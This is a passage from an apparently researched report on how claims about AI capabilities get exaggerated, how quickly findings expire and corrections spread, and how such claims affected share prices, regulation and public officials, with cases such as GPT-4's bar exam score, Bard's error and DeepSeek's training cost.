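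A finding can count as expired while the problem it describes is still common. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the citations in ChatGPT's literature reviews were fake. The threshold for expiry is a fifth of the original effect, so this finding would count as expired even if 11% of citations, or one in nine, were still fake. The newest models rarely make up citations, though some models still do. Because the verdict is based on a trend line, a finding can also expire while the effect stays strong in particular models.

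Queen and Zou report that most of the findings had either stopped holding or become substantially weaker within 15 months of publication. Gubaylovsky (Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*), a Russian news report, gives an average of 16 months for those that stopped holding. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post from the day after the study came out, said most claims were untrue "after a few months". That period is too short, and fewer than half of the claims had stopped holding.

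These percentages describe 50 famous findings, most of them about a weakness or a bias, and don't apply to claims about AI in general. Developers know about famous weaknesses and can train against them, so obscure ones may last longer. Few of the 50 are claims of success like "GPT-4 passed the bar exam", which tend to become truer with time. Striking results also attract citations, and they often shrink when measured again even if nothing has changed. Queen and Zou checked that they could reproduce the original effects, which should limit this problem.

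An expired finding may also have been correct when it was published, as Walters and Wilder's was about the ChatGPT of 2023.

### Out of date on publication

METR published its first trial in July 2025, with data that ran into June. Most studies of AI take much longer to publish. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 evaluations of language models published from 2023 to November 2026. Of the 2026 publications whose newest tested model had an identifiable successor, 97% came out after that successor was released. Gabashvili also cites a separate analysis of 5,343 medical papers, which found that the newest model tested was typically 14 months old at publication.

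Slow peer review only partly explains why journal articles test outdated models. Among the articles published after the tested model had a successor, and whose submission dates Gabashvili could trace, about 81% were already outdated when the journal received them. Models tested in preprints were about 109 days newer than those in journal articles, even when the age of the journal articles' models was measured at submission. Some researchers evidently start with an old model, or take a long time to run the study and write it up.

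Turner cites an April 2026 paper in *PLOS One*, which reported that doctoral students consistently outperform "generative AI" on some kinds of exam question. The researchers tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They acknowledged this in their discussion section, which fewer people will read than the conclusion.

A study of old models can still be useful. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* describes an Oxford University study in which people often got wrong health advice from chatbots, mostly because of how they phrased their questions. The *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose objected that it had tested only GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Reiter (2026), in *comparing performance of llms is not very interesting*, calls the same study one of the best papers he had recently read. He argues that if several obsolete models fail in the same way, the technology itself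 may have a limitation. That justifies further investigation, but models of the same period tend to have similar training, so they can share a weakness that the next generation lacks. Part of the difficulty in the Oxford study came from the users, who would be the same with a newer model.

Stating which model was tested, and when, would prevent many of these misunderstandings. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) contrasts a dated observation, that GPT-4o scored 68% in September 2024, with the sentence "Large language models achieve 68%". The second can become false over time, even if it was accurate when written. Iacono audited 40 studies, chosen for variety and not at random. Only seven identified the exact model version they had tested, and only three had clearly rerun any of their tests on a newer one.

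## How far claims and corrections spread

The individual cases above can't show how often claims get exaggerated or how far corrections travel. Researchers have measured both across many cases, but the main studies cover health news, Twitter rumours and published experiments, not AI claims, so applying their results to AI takes some judgment.

### How a result loses its conditions

A capability claim usually passes through several writers, and most of them work from the previous version instead of the experiment.

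1. Researchers write a paper. Its abstract has room for the result but not for every condition. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts of AI evaluation papers turn a finding about a particular model into a finding about "AI".
2. A press office writes a release that puts the main claim in the first sentence or two. Any conditions come lower down.
3. An editor writes a headline of about ten words. "Near the passing threshold" becomes "passes".
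4. Someone posts the headline, or a few figures from the paper without what they measure, as with the "cooked" doctors of August 2026.

Nobody has to lie, because each version is close to the one before, as when OpenAI's "test takers" became lawyers in the Forbes headline.

### Exaggeration that starts in the press release

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) measured steps 2 and 3 in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*. They collected 462 health-related press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, the peer-reviewed papers behind them, and 668 news stories. They looked for advice to readers, claims of cause and effect based on correlations, and claims about people based on research in animals or cells. They counted anything stronger than the paper's own wording as exaggeration. For example, if a paper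 reported that wine drinkers had more cancer, the claim that wine "might increase" the risk was exaggerated, and the claim that it "increases" the risk was more so.

Between 33% and 40% of the releases were exaggerated, depending on the type of claim. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with 348 releases from the same universities in 2014 and 2015. The table shows the share of exaggerated news stories in each study.

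| Type of exaggeration | 2011, release exaggerated | 2011, release accurate | 2014–15, release exaggerated | 2014–15, release accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |
| Cause from correlation | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| Animals to people | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |

The results for causal claims and animal research held up well, but the result for advice disappeared. Bratton and colleagues suspect their measure was the problem, because it would count a press officer as exaggerating for adding a sensible warning against eating too much chocolate to a press release about a study of chocolate's benefits.

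So journalists seem to get much of the blame for wording that came from press releases. Scientists share the responsibility because they approve the releases, as Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) point out in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*. But both studies are observational, and a striking topic may tempt both press officers and reporters to exaggerate. If so, an accurate release would help less than the table suggests.

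It is less clear whether exaggeration helps a press release get coverage. In 2011, exaggerated releases were about 7 percentage points more likely to lead to a news story for all three types of claim, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Bratton and colleagues also found no significant difference, though they cite a Dutch study of 129 releases in which exaggerated ones were 1.5 times as likely to make the news. Exaggerated releases did better in all six British comparisons, so exaggeration probably gives a small advantage that these samples are too small to measure precisely. Honest wording doesn't seem to reduce coverage much. In 2011, 69% of releases with a caveat about cause and effect got coverage, compared with 51% of those without one, although few releases had one.

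Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) found that causal overstatement in press releases became less common after academic research on health news, in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*.

The University of Reading's announcement about Eugene Goostman and Alibaba's about reading comprehension fit this pattern, but AI launches are harder to study this way. Sumner and colleagues could use a peer-reviewed paper as their baseline. A company launching a model often runs the test, writes the report and sells the product, so there may be no independent account to compare with the announcement.

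### True and false stories on Twitter

The best-known study of step 4 is *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018). It covers tweets from 2006 to 2017 about stories that six fact-checking organisations had investigated. These tweets formed about 126,000 cascades, each consisting of an original tweet and all its retweets, and involved about 3 million people.

False stories spread further and faster than true ones. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of retweet chains for false stories reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. These figures include only people who retweeted a story, so many more will have seen it. The effect was strongest for politics but also held for science.

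Vosoughi and colleagues found that a false story was 70% more likely to be retweeted than a true one, after allowing for differences between accounts. The accounts that spread false stories had fewer followers than those that spread true ones, and automated accounts spread both at the same rate. The researchers suspect that novelty explains the difference, because the false stories contained more that was new compared with what users had seen in the previous 60 days. This explanation would fit AI claims too, since "AI passes the bar exam" is news, while a correction about the comparison group adds a detail to a story people have already seen.

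Later work has narrowed the finding. Large cascades tend to be deep, meaning that a story passes through a long chain of people. *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021) compared cascades of the same size and concluded that true and false news probably spread in much the same way, except that false news is more infectious. The depth figures are also partly guesswork, because Twitter attributes every retweet to the original poster and researchers must infer who passed a story to whom. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) warns that the possible error grows with the size of the cascade. Neither objection affects the number of people who retweeted.

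The larger problem is that the study compares false stories with unrelated true ones that a fact-checker thought worth investigating, which leaves out ordinary true news and corrections of the false stories. It therefore doesn't show whether Bloom's reply about the Erdős problems reached as many people as Weil's post.

A correction attached to a claim can spread along with it. X (formerly Twitter) lets users write "community notes" that appear under misleading posts. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* compared posts that received a note with a statistical estimate of how the same posts would have done without one, and found sizable drops in engagement. Google similarly agreed to show the Gemini video only with its explanation.

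### Attention after a retraction

A retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a paper. Peng, Romero and Horvát (*Dynamics of cross-platform attention to retracted papers*, 2022) tracked mentions of 3,851 retracted papers on social media, in the news, on blogs and in reference works such as Wikipedia. They matched each retracted paper with five unretracted papers from the same journal with similar dates and authors.

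Papers that journals later retracted received more attention in their first six months than matched papers that were not retracted, and the gap was larger in the news than on social media. But 93.6% of the retracted papers got no mentions in the month before retraction, so there was almost no attention left to reduce. Peng and colleagues conclude that retraction is not an effective way to reduce attention to bad papers.

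That conclusion depends on what a retraction is for. The papers did get a burst of mentions afterwards, nearly all about the retraction, and presumably some people who saw those mentions had seen the original claim. The data don't show how many. They also leave out posts that don't link to the paper or give its identifier, which probably includes most posts about GPT-4 and the bar exam.

*Media and social media attention to retracted articles according to Altmetric* compares the attention given to 3,097 articles with the attention given to their retraction notices. An article and its notice typically got about the same amount. But among the 168 popular articles, 156 got more attention than their notices, and ten notices got none.

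Researchers who cite papers may be better informed than the public. *Retraction Models and Data* (2026) uses citations to test mathematical models in which news of a retraction spreads well when the finding is widely known. More highly cited papers did lose significantly more citations after retraction. They also had more citations to lose, but the result is at least a counterexample to the idea that retractions don't affect famous errors.

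Most flawed findings are never retracted; other researchers just fail to reproduce them. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) covers 80 papers from leading psychology, economics and general science journals whose experiments other teams had repeated. The papers that failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than those that held up. The gap did not change after the failures were published, and only 12% of later citations mentioned the failure. One sentence in the paper describes the gap as "cited almost 16 times more per year", which is easy to misread as sixteen times as many citations.

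Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, reached a more hopeful result with 228 papers that had failed to replicate. They compared each paper with its own earlier trend, because papers that fail may differ in other ways from papers that succeed. After the failure, citations were 14% lower than expected, about 21 a year instead of 24, and the shortfall grew over time. The two results are compatible, because a heavily cited paper can lose a seventh of its citations and still be cited more than a sounder one. Clark and colleagues admit that some readers will find a correction of that size and speed inadequate.

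### What people believe after a correction

In experiments on belief, everyone in the corrected group sees the correction, so the results don't show how far corrections spread. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. On average, a correction did not completely remove the effect of the misinformation, but the remaining effect was small (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no effect and 1 is the maximum).

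Researchers have argued at length over the evidence on correcting science misinformation. A 2023 meta-analysis by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín concluded that attempts to debunk it "were, on average, not successful". After they fixed some coding errors, the effect was 0.11 standard deviations, which is not distinguishable from zero.

Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this figure averages the effect of the correction with the effect of the misinformation that remains afterwards. Suppose people rate a false claim at 30 out of 100 before reading an article that supports it, 70 after reading it, and 50 after seeing a correction. The meta-analysis would record the 20-point drop as +20, and the 20 points by which the final rating still exceeds the first as −20. The average is zero, although the correction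 undid half of the article's effect.

Simmons (2025) had made the same objection a few months earlier in *Meaningless Means #4*. After separating the two measures, Simmons got 0.48 standard deviations for the correction and −0.39 for the belief that persisted, but advised readers not to cite either number because the underlying studies are too different to average.

In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2025) put the effect of corrections at 0.39. They defend the pooled figure partly on the practical ground that only 28% of the experiments measured both outcomes. They also define debunking as eliminating a false belief, a standard that corrections do not meet. The definition is legitimate, but a reader who sees "not successful" in an abstract will probably conclude that corrections do nothing.

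The two sides disagree about how many citing papers made that mistake. Butler and colleagues checked 52 papers that cite the meta-analysis and counted 18 (35%) that used it as evidence that corrections don't work. Chan and Albarracín counted six in the same 52. Even by their count, about one in nine of the papers left out the conditions on the meta-analysis's findings.

Corrections seem to work on people who see them, but only partly. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections were weaker when the misinformation came from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, or when the correction came after a delay. Corrections were stronger when they came from the original source. By these criteria, the bar exam percentile is among the hardest claims to correct, and the Erdős claim, which OpenAI's own researchers took back, is among the easiest.

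### Research on AI claims themselves

Very little research from 2025 or 2026 seems to follow AI claims from a paper to the news and then count who saw the correction. *Frontier Lag* is probably the closest. Across 18,565 abstracts, it found that the odds of a sweeping claim about "AI" rose by about 23% with each year of publication, before correcting for classification errors. It describes how a hypothetical headline such as "AI fails at clinical diagnosis" could then mislead a doctor. *RIGOURATE* (2026) uses papers and reviews from two major machine-learning conferences to train a system that scores how far a paper's claims go beyond its evidence, but it doesn't cover what happens after publication.

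A reasonable start would be to repeat the 2011 press release study with AI announcements. For each model launch in a year, someone could compare the company's technical report with its blog post and the news stories, and record which of the report's conditions they kept. How far a claim spreads is harder to measure, because many posts repeat it without linking to anything.

### How long the corrections took

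The delay before a correction is easier to measure. The table covers seven of the cases, from fastest to slowest.

| Claim | First correction | What happened later | What a checker needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 solved ten Erdős problems | About a day | OpenAI staff deleted most of the posts | Knowledge of what "open" meant on Bloom's site |
| GPT-4 aced MIT's coursework | 2 days | Withdrawn after 9 days | The test questions and code |
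| Cursor's agents built a browser | 2 days | An outsider had tried it by day 9 | The public code |
| Gemini talked about live video | Within 5 days | Google agreed to unlist the video after about nine months | An answer from Google |
| Google's AI made doctors obsolete | 6 days after the paper | | The paper |
| Devin did a freelance job | About a month | Customers could test it after nine months | The job posting and a close look at the video |
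| GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the bar exam | 65 days | Journal version after 382 days | A new comparison group |

Public data explains much of the order. Anyone who could program could examine the MIT test set and Cursor's code, while Cognition had given outsiders only a video. Google held the missing information internally, but a journalist only had to ask for it.

GPT-4's bar exam result is the exception, because much of the material for checking it was available. But Martínez had to trace the percentile to its source and then work out a better one, which takes much longer than showing that a browser doesn't compile.

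A recognised authority also helps a correction spread. Bloom could settle the Erdős claim alone, and the bar examiners could have done the same for GPT-4 if they had published percentiles. Without those figures, readers had to weigh a doctoral student's estimate against the claims of OpenAI and two law professors. The MIT case had no outside authority, but three of the paper's authors disowned it, which was almost as effective.

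Seven cases are too few to separate these causes, and all seven are claims that were corrected. The table leaves out the internal Google note about ChatGPT passing a coding interview because outsiders never had anything to check. A table of every viral claim would include many that were never corrected, and the average delay would look much longer.

The delays matter more because models change so quickly. OpenAI released GPT-4 about three and a half months after ChatGPT, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 about six months after Claude Opus 4. These gaps are only a rough yardstick, but Martínez's working paper came out in well under three and a half months, while the journal version took more than a year. GPT-4 came out before the medical examiners had published their results on ChatGPT.

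Martínez's main objection still applies despite coming late, because a percentile based on February candidates would inflate any later model's result too. Late corrections are easy to dismiss as out of date, which is fair when they concern a score, since the next model will probably beat it.

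## What claims and corrections did to share prices and investment

Corrections to viral AI claims took between a day and two months, but investors often react to a claim within hours. Every trade has a price and a time, so market data show the reaction in more detail than social media does. The data are hard to use, though, because share prices also move every day for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Alphabet and the Bard error

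Google announced Bard, its rival to ChatGPT, on 6 February 2023. An online advertisement showed Bard crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. A European telescope had taken the first such picture in 2004, according to IOL's *Google’s parent company loses more than $100 billion* (2023). Reuters spotted the mistake first. *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* (Coulter and Bensinger) reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value on 8 February.

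To estimate how much of a fall like this an event caused, economists use an event study. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, defines the abnormal return as the actual return minus the return one would have expected without the event. The expected return usually comes from the market model:

expected return = α + β × market return

Here β measures how strongly the share moves with the market, and α is its average return on a day when the market is flat. Researchers estimate both from earlier prices, such as those from the previous 120 trading days. When they have no earlier prices, they can set α to 0 and β to 1, which assumes the share would have matched the market. MacKinlay recommends this shortcut only where necessary, but it is good enough for a first estimate.

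1. Alphabet closed at $107.64 on Tuesday and $99.37 on Wednesday, a return of −7.68%.
2. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, returned −1.11% that Wednesday, according to Valetkevitch (2023), in *Wall St falls after recent strong gains*.
3. The abnormal return is −7.68% − (−1.11%) = −6.57%.

By this estimate, about $85 billion of the $100 billion loss was specific to Alphabet. Other models give similar results. Using a β of 1.15, one estimate from that spring, puts the Alphabet-specific fall at 6.4%, and comparing Alphabet with the Nasdaq index puts it at 6.0%. All three estimates slightly understate the effect, because Alphabet contributed most to the fall in both indexes that day.

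The calculation removes the effect of news that affected every company, such as remarks by Federal Reserve officials that day about raising interest rates further, but not the effect of other news about Alphabet. Microsoft had demonstrated a version of its Bing search engine with ChatGPT functions on Tuesday. On Wednesday morning Google held a live-streamed presentation that didn't explain how or when Bard would become part of its search engine. According to BusinessLive (2023), the error came to light just before that presentation. Alphabet's shares opened at $102.05, so about two thirds of the day's loss had happened before regular trading began. Daily prices can't show how much of the loss came from the wrong answer, the thin presentation or Microsoft's lead.

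The astronomy mistake itself probably had little effect on Alphabet's share price, since people already knew that chatbots made things up. Investors seem to have taken it as a sign that Google was falling behind in AI. Bloomberg's *Alphabet's $100 Billion Stock Swoon Shows AI Stakes Are Rising* (2023) reports that the fall continued on Thursday and took the two-day loss to about $170 billion. The shares had dropped only 2.8% shortly before, when Alphabet's earnings missed analysts' estimates. By mid-April they were at about $109, higher than before the error, although the market as a whole had barely moved.

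Alphabet's shares rose about 5% the day after Google launched Gemini with an edited demo video in December 2023, while the S&P 500 rose less than 1%. The launch also included benchmark results that put Gemini ahead of GPT-4, so the video can't explain the whole gain. The shares fell between 1% and 2% when Bloomberg reported how Google had made the video. If the video had produced most of the gain, they should have fallen further.

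### DeepSeek and the price of Nvidia

The largest fall in share prices followed a claim about cost. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), an analysis by an economist at Italy's central bank, describes R1 as roughly level with OpenAI's o1 on mathematical and scientific reasoning. DeepSeek charged about one twenty-seventh of what OpenAI charged for o1-preview.

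People also repeated the claim that training had cost $5.6 million. If a company could build a leading model that cheaply, AI companies might need far fewer chips than investors had assumed. On Monday 27 January, shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of those chips, fell nearly 17%, cutting its market value by $589 billion (Channels TV, 2025, *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600bn In Value As Chinese AI Firm Jolts Shares*). The loss was about a fifth of what the company had gained in three years (McKenna, 2025, *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*).

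The exact figure was $5.576 million, and it covered less than most people assumed:

- It was the computing cost of the base model, DeepSeek-V3, on which the company built R1. A later paper put the computing for R1's own reinforcement-learning stage at about $294,000.
- It left out earlier research and ablation experiments, in which developers remove parts of a system to see what each contributes.
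- DeepSeek got it by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, so it doesn't include buying the chips or paying staff.

The figure still suggested a real saving. Taboga cites Stanford University's estimates of $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which also cover only computing. But DeepSeek's costs were self-reported, and analysts later questioned them.

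DeepSeek had published the figure, along with what it excluded, in December 2024, so investors had the claim and its main caveats for about a month before they reacted. The public attention was new on 27 January. By then DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US App Store, a week after R1's release, as *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) recounts. MacKinlay's method assumes that prices reflect news immediately, but here they didn't.

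The delay also makes it harder to choose which day to study. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that the shares most exposed to AI outperform the least exposed around major model releases. Its calendar of events lists both 20 January and 27 January, the second because the market reacted that day. Choosing a date because prices moved guarantees that researchers will find a price movement on it.

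Taboga compares the companies whose shares fell after DeepSeek R1 with those whose shares fell after Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026.

| Price change | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI lab) | no figure | −17.1% |
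| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI lab) | no figure | −35.1% |

The indexes fell by almost the same amount, but the losses fell on different companies. Moonshot did not claim that Kimi K3 was unusually cheap to train, and it priced the model close to the leading ones. The release was bad news mainly for companies selling similar models, including Zhipu, which had made the best downloadable model until then. The difference fits the view that investors in 2025 were reacting to the cost claim.

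Taboga doesn't treat any of these numbers as the effect of a model release, because companies were reporting earnings in both periods and the war between the US and Iran was escalating again in July 2026. Taboga doesn't treat the falls as an upper limit on the effect either, because good news on the same days could have hidden a larger one.

Nvidia's shares rose almost 9% the day after the crash. In July 2025 it became the first company worth $4 trillion, up from about $3.5 trillion before the crash. Its revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later, and in November 2026 it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion. Cheaper models seem to have increased the use of AI by much more than they reduced its cost. Weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, grew from 0.53 trillion tokens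 in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026.

The prediction that cheap training would shrink demand for chips has been wrong so far. Selling on 27 January wasn't necessarily foolish, though, because investors had to act before anyone could check it.

### Falls with several explanations

On 19 August 2025, the day after Fortune's story that 95% of AI pilots fail, Nvidia fell about 3.5% and the data-analysis company Palantir about 9%. Many commentators linked the falls to the story. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said a few days earlier that investors were overexcited about AI, and traders were waiting for a speech by the chair of the Federal Reserve that Friday. The report behind the 95% figure was a weak justification for falls that large, though it may have given nervous investors a reason to sell.

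In early February 2026, shares in software and data companies fell after Anthropic released plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its assistant for office tasks. One plug-in was for legal work, and shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research, fell about 16% in a day. There was hardly a claim to correct here. The tools were real but only days old, so nobody could yet know how much of these companies' business they would replace.

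### Bitcoin and the undisclosed weaknesses

Bitcoin's fall in December 2026 is the hardest of these cases to interpret, because the people who know how serious the finding is have agreed not to publish it. Several announcements came within a week, and many people conflated them.

1. On 30 November Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, the kind of mathematics behind much post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase responded that the research did not break Bitcoin.
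2. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They added that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*.
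3. On 3 December bitcoin fell 13% and touched $50,926, its lowest price since August 2024, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026).
4. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that they had made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, didn't affect the US post-quantum standards and had nothing to do with Anthropic's lattice papers. They named no algorithm.

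Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, warned the day before the joint statement that people were mixing up the lattice papers with the undisclosed discoveries. A separate NSA notice added to the confusion by calling the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile that with the milder statement issued the same day.

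A rumour also spread on social media that an AI had broken RSA-2048, a standard that protects much of the internet and relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break it. Tangermann (2026) also considers the rumour overblown in *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography*.

That correction offered little reassurance to bitcoin holders, because Bitcoin doesn't use RSA to authorise payments. Its signatures, which prove that an owner approved a payment, rely on a different kind of mathematics, elliptic curves, and the joint statement left open whether the weaknesses affect those too. The chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare had told people to assume that two common methods were affected, including the one Bitcoin uses for signatures, according to Euronews' *Bitcoin sinks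 to two-year low after NSA warning on AI and cryptography* (2026). On 3 December, experts, who could judge only what was public, told Geller that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption (*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, 2026).

The joint statement reassured the market only briefly. Bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, then gave up the gain by mid-afternoon.

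It is unclear how much of the fall the news caused. An analyst at the investment firm CoinShares attributed the selling on 3 December "in significant part" to the NSA's warning, and the timing supports that. But bitcoin had been falling for months. On 7 December it traded at around $46,500, down 20% in a week and more than 40% since early September. That implies a price of about $58,000 a week earlier and at least $77,500 in early September, so more than half of the fall since September came before the NSA's warning.

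An abnormal return measured against other cryptocurrencies wouldn't settle the question, because ether, XRP and Solana also fell sharply on 3 December, presumably on the same fears. If the news lowered their prices too, subtracting their returns would hide its effect.

### AI washing and the law

A fall in share price doesn't mean that anyone broke the law. Google's share price fell over a wrong fact about a telescope, without any need for a lawsuit. The legal cases concern AI washing, which means misleading customers or investors about how much AI a product uses or what that AI can do.

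The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought its first cases over misleading AI claims in March 2024, against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*, Delphia had advertised AI that could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big", and Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC found the claims false and misleading. Reuters' *US SEC fines two investment advisers over AI claims* (2024) reports that the two firms agreed to pay a combined $400,000 without admitting or denying the charges. Delphia's share was $225,000, according to PLANADVISER's *2 Advisers Fined for ‘AI Washing’ Marketing Violations*.

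That autumn, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel (2024), the SEC settled with another adviser, its parent company, its chief executive and a board member over alleged false claims that AI was making automated trades.

In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate. They allege that he raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when contractors in the Philippines were completing them by hand.

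Most of these cases are about whether the AI existed or did the work, which investigators can establish from a company's records. The viral claims in the earlier sections were mostly about how well a real system performed. When OpenAI said GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, the score was real but the comparison group was badly chosen. It would be much harder to prove that anyone meant to deceive in a case like that.

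The closest legal case to a viral capability claim involves DoNotPay, a company that sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers, alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. A final order in early 2025 required the company to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers, and stop making such claims without evidence. The FTC requires advertisers to have evidence for a claim before they make it, so the agency didn't need to show how the chatbot compared with lawyers. Martínez had no such rule and had to work out GPT-4's percentile himself.

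Private lawsuits are growing too. *AI-Washing Liability* (Sneider, 2026) cites a Stanford Law School database that lists 53 AI-related shareholder class actions up to mid-2025, and gives a median settlement of $11.5 million. In court, lawyers use event studies to assess damages. They estimate the abnormal return on the day the truth came out and treat it as a measure of how much the false statement had inflated the price. If a correction doesn't move the price, shareholders have a hard time showing that they lost anything.

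The strictest rules apply when a company first sells shares to the public. In the United States it must file a registration statement, and buyers can sue over a false statement in it that matters to investors, without proving that the company meant to mislead them. The legal protection that public companies usually have for forecasts doesn't cover a first sale of shares.

Anthropic filed a share-sale document in 2026. In an amended version on 10 November, it said it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress "based on what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed in current ones. Anthropic's 2025 announcement that Claude had beaten every human candidate on its hiring exam needed a footnote and an essay two months later to clarify it. A similar claim in the share-sale document would expose the company to lawsuits if it misled buyers on something important.

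### Who bears the loss

There are reasons to doubt that markets reliably correct themselves after viral AI claims, although some people are reassured that Nvidia regained its losses within months and that the correction to the Gemini video cost Alphabet very little. Researchers have known since the 1960s that share prices tend to keep drifting for weeks after a company reports surprising earnings, so investors take time to absorb even simple, public numbers. The caveats to DeepSeek's training cost had been public for a month before the crash and didn't prevent it. In the bitcoin case, investors can't absorb a correction because the details that would settle the matter are secret.

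Even a fast correction doesn't compensate anyone for their losses. Someone who sold Nvidia shares on 27 January 2025 and stayed out of the market got nothing back when the price recovered. When a false claim inflates a price, anyone who sells before the correction keeps the gain, and the buyer bears the loss.

Many of the claims come from private companies, which have no daily share price to adjust when a claim is corrected. Prosecutors say Nate ran out of money and sold its assets in January 2023, leaving its investors with almost nothing. They brought charges more than two years later. A fine doesn't normally help such investors either, because it goes to the US Treasury unless the regulator sets up a fund for the people who lost money.

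Investors don't always lose money on a company that made a misleading claim, though. Cognition reportedly raised $175 million at a $2 billion valuation in April 2024, the same month that Carl Brown debunked its Upwork video. By September 2025 investors valued the company at more than $10 billion, so its early backers had gained on paper. Similarly, Thomson Reuters agreed to buy Casetext, which had promoted GPT-4's bar exam percentile, for $650 million in June 2023, a month after Martínez posted his re-evaluation. The percentile probably mattered little to the price, because a buyer of that size could test Casetext's assistant for itself. Small investors and customers usually can't run their own tests, and the SEC and FTC cases were meant to protect them.

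## What the public and policymakers came to believe

Investors' reactions to a claim about AI appear in share prices within hours. It is harder to tell what judges, politicians and the public came to believe, but officials sometimes repeat a claim in a report or speech, and some members of the public have given researchers forecasts that can be scored for accuracy.

### The Chief Justice and the bar exam

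On 31 December 2023 John Roberts, the Chief Justice of the United States, published an annual report on the federal courts and devoted it to AI. He wrote that law professors were describing "with both awe and angst" how AI could apparently get B grades for law school coursework and pass the bar exam, according to a sentence quoted by Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who has brought copyright suits against AI companies.

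When Roberts's *2023 Year-end Report on the Federal Judiciary* came out, Martínez's re-evaluation of GPT-4's bar exam result had been online for seven months. The re-evaluation doesn't contradict Roberts, who mentioned only a pass and not the 90th percentile, and GPT-4 almost certainly did pass. The most prominent official use of the bar exam claim therefore needed no correction, though Roberts's mention of Bs was a little generous, since a B was GPT-4's best grade in the Maryland study. A law journal reprinted the report the next year (Roberts, 2024).

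The word "AI" in the sentence is too broad, because GPT-4 passed the exam but the chatbots most people could use for free at the time had not. According to Fortune (2024), the report came out days after fake AI-generated citations turned up in a case involving Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer. Cohen had used Google's Bard.

Roberts seems to have been wary of AI despite the exam result. He called citing invented cases "always a bad idea" and wrote that any use of AI "requires caution and humility". Butterick objects to a different part of the report, in which Roberts lists phones that recognise faces and televisions that respond to speech as everyday examples of AI. The consequences are minor if a television mishears a command. Butterick thinks the comparison makes AI in the courts look more familiar and less risky than it is.

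### Claims with no test attached

The bar exam claim could be checked because it specified an exam, but some of the largest claims officials have heard don't specify any task.

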